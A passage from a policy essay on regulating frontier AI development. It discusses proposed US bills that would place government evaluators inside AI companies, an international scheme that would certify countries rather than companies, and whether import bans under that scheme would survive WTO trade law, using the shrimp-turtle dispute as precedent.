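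The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This requirement makes most sense if it depends on where a company is established, because evaluators need an office to work in and staff to question. They could learn about an unreleased model while the company was still training it, but the US government couldn't place them in a laboratory in Hangzhou. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would mean controlling training. Most of its measures would start only after eighteen months.

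Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also supports independent monitors inside companies and wants the law to require every company to have them.

The July version of the third proposal, the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, covers both "development and deployment" in interstate and foreign commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains that this version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency even if its developer used it only internally. The sponsors have since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

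An older bill, from September 2025, shows how a country with its own developers can use a market-based rule to gain access to the model itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would forbid deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. This is formally a condition for selling, much like the EU's, but American officials could use a search warrant to enforce it.

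### Certifying countries instead of companies

Most governments have neither a frontier developer nor a market large enough to impose strict conditions alone. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way for such governments to act together. It has four steps:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for the oversight of AI development.
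2. An international organisation checks whether each country enforces the standards in its territory. It certifies countries, not companies or models.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

One proposed model is civil aviation. An international organisation audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and other countries can refuse flights from those that fall short.

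Suppose the EU, South Korea, Brazil and seven other countries join, and the Emirates doesn't. The Singapore company can't sell a model trained in the Emirates in any of the ten. The company can move its training to a certified country, or the Emirates can start supervising training runs to keep its data-centre business. Either way, the members use access to their markets to get training supervised where it takes place, even though none of them could supervise it in the Emirates themselves.

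Regulating jointly also helps countries with small markets. If compliance costs $50 million and each of ten countries offers a margin of $20 million, a company would stay out of any country that acted alone. Together they offer $200 million for meeting one set of standards. The members could also promise not to cut each other off without notice, which would address the weakness that the June order exposed. That promise would do little unless the United States made it, since most of the leading developers are American.

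A ban on products whose supply chains involve AI would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, and weights that anyone can download don't pass through customs. The ban would work best against large companies that sell access to a model openly and would lose contracts if they lied about its origin. A country could also pass good laws to get its certificate and then not enforce them, so the organisation would have to keep inspecting countries after certifying them.

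### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to treat a product from one member worse than a like product from another. A ban based on country of origin seems to break that promise directly. A developer in an uncertified country would lose its customers because of its government's failings, even if its model was as safe as any other.

The usual reply is that trade law has exceptions. Governments may restrict trade in goods where necessary to protect human life or health, and the agreement on services contains a similar exception. They may not use either exception to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise protection of local firms.

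The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under an exception for conserving natural resources, but found that the United States was applying the ban unfairly. It had demanded that other countries adopt essentially the American programme, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States made the rules more flexible and offered talks to the countries that had complained.

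A certification scheme for AI could follow that example. The members would have to let any country join, accept different laws that achieve the same protection, and negotiate before they banned anything. The shrimp case is also a warning for them. In 1998 the Appellate Body criticized the United States partly for refusing shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets merely because it came from an uncertified country.

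To avoid the same criticism, the members might have to admit a model from an uncertified country if its developer could prove that it met the standards. That would be fairer to the developer, but it would reduce the pressure on its government. The members could answer that compliance is harder to prove for a model than for shrimp. An inspector can look at a net on the dock, but checking how a company secured its weights and what it did with an unreleased model requires access to the data centre, which the uncertified country's government may refuse.

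A ruling might not settle a dispute anyway, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 and a government that loses before a lower panel can block the result by appealing. An excluded country would be more likely to respond with tariffs, as the United States has threatened to do over European fines. Ten small countries could resist that pressure better together than separately, but it would be much easier if the United States were a member.
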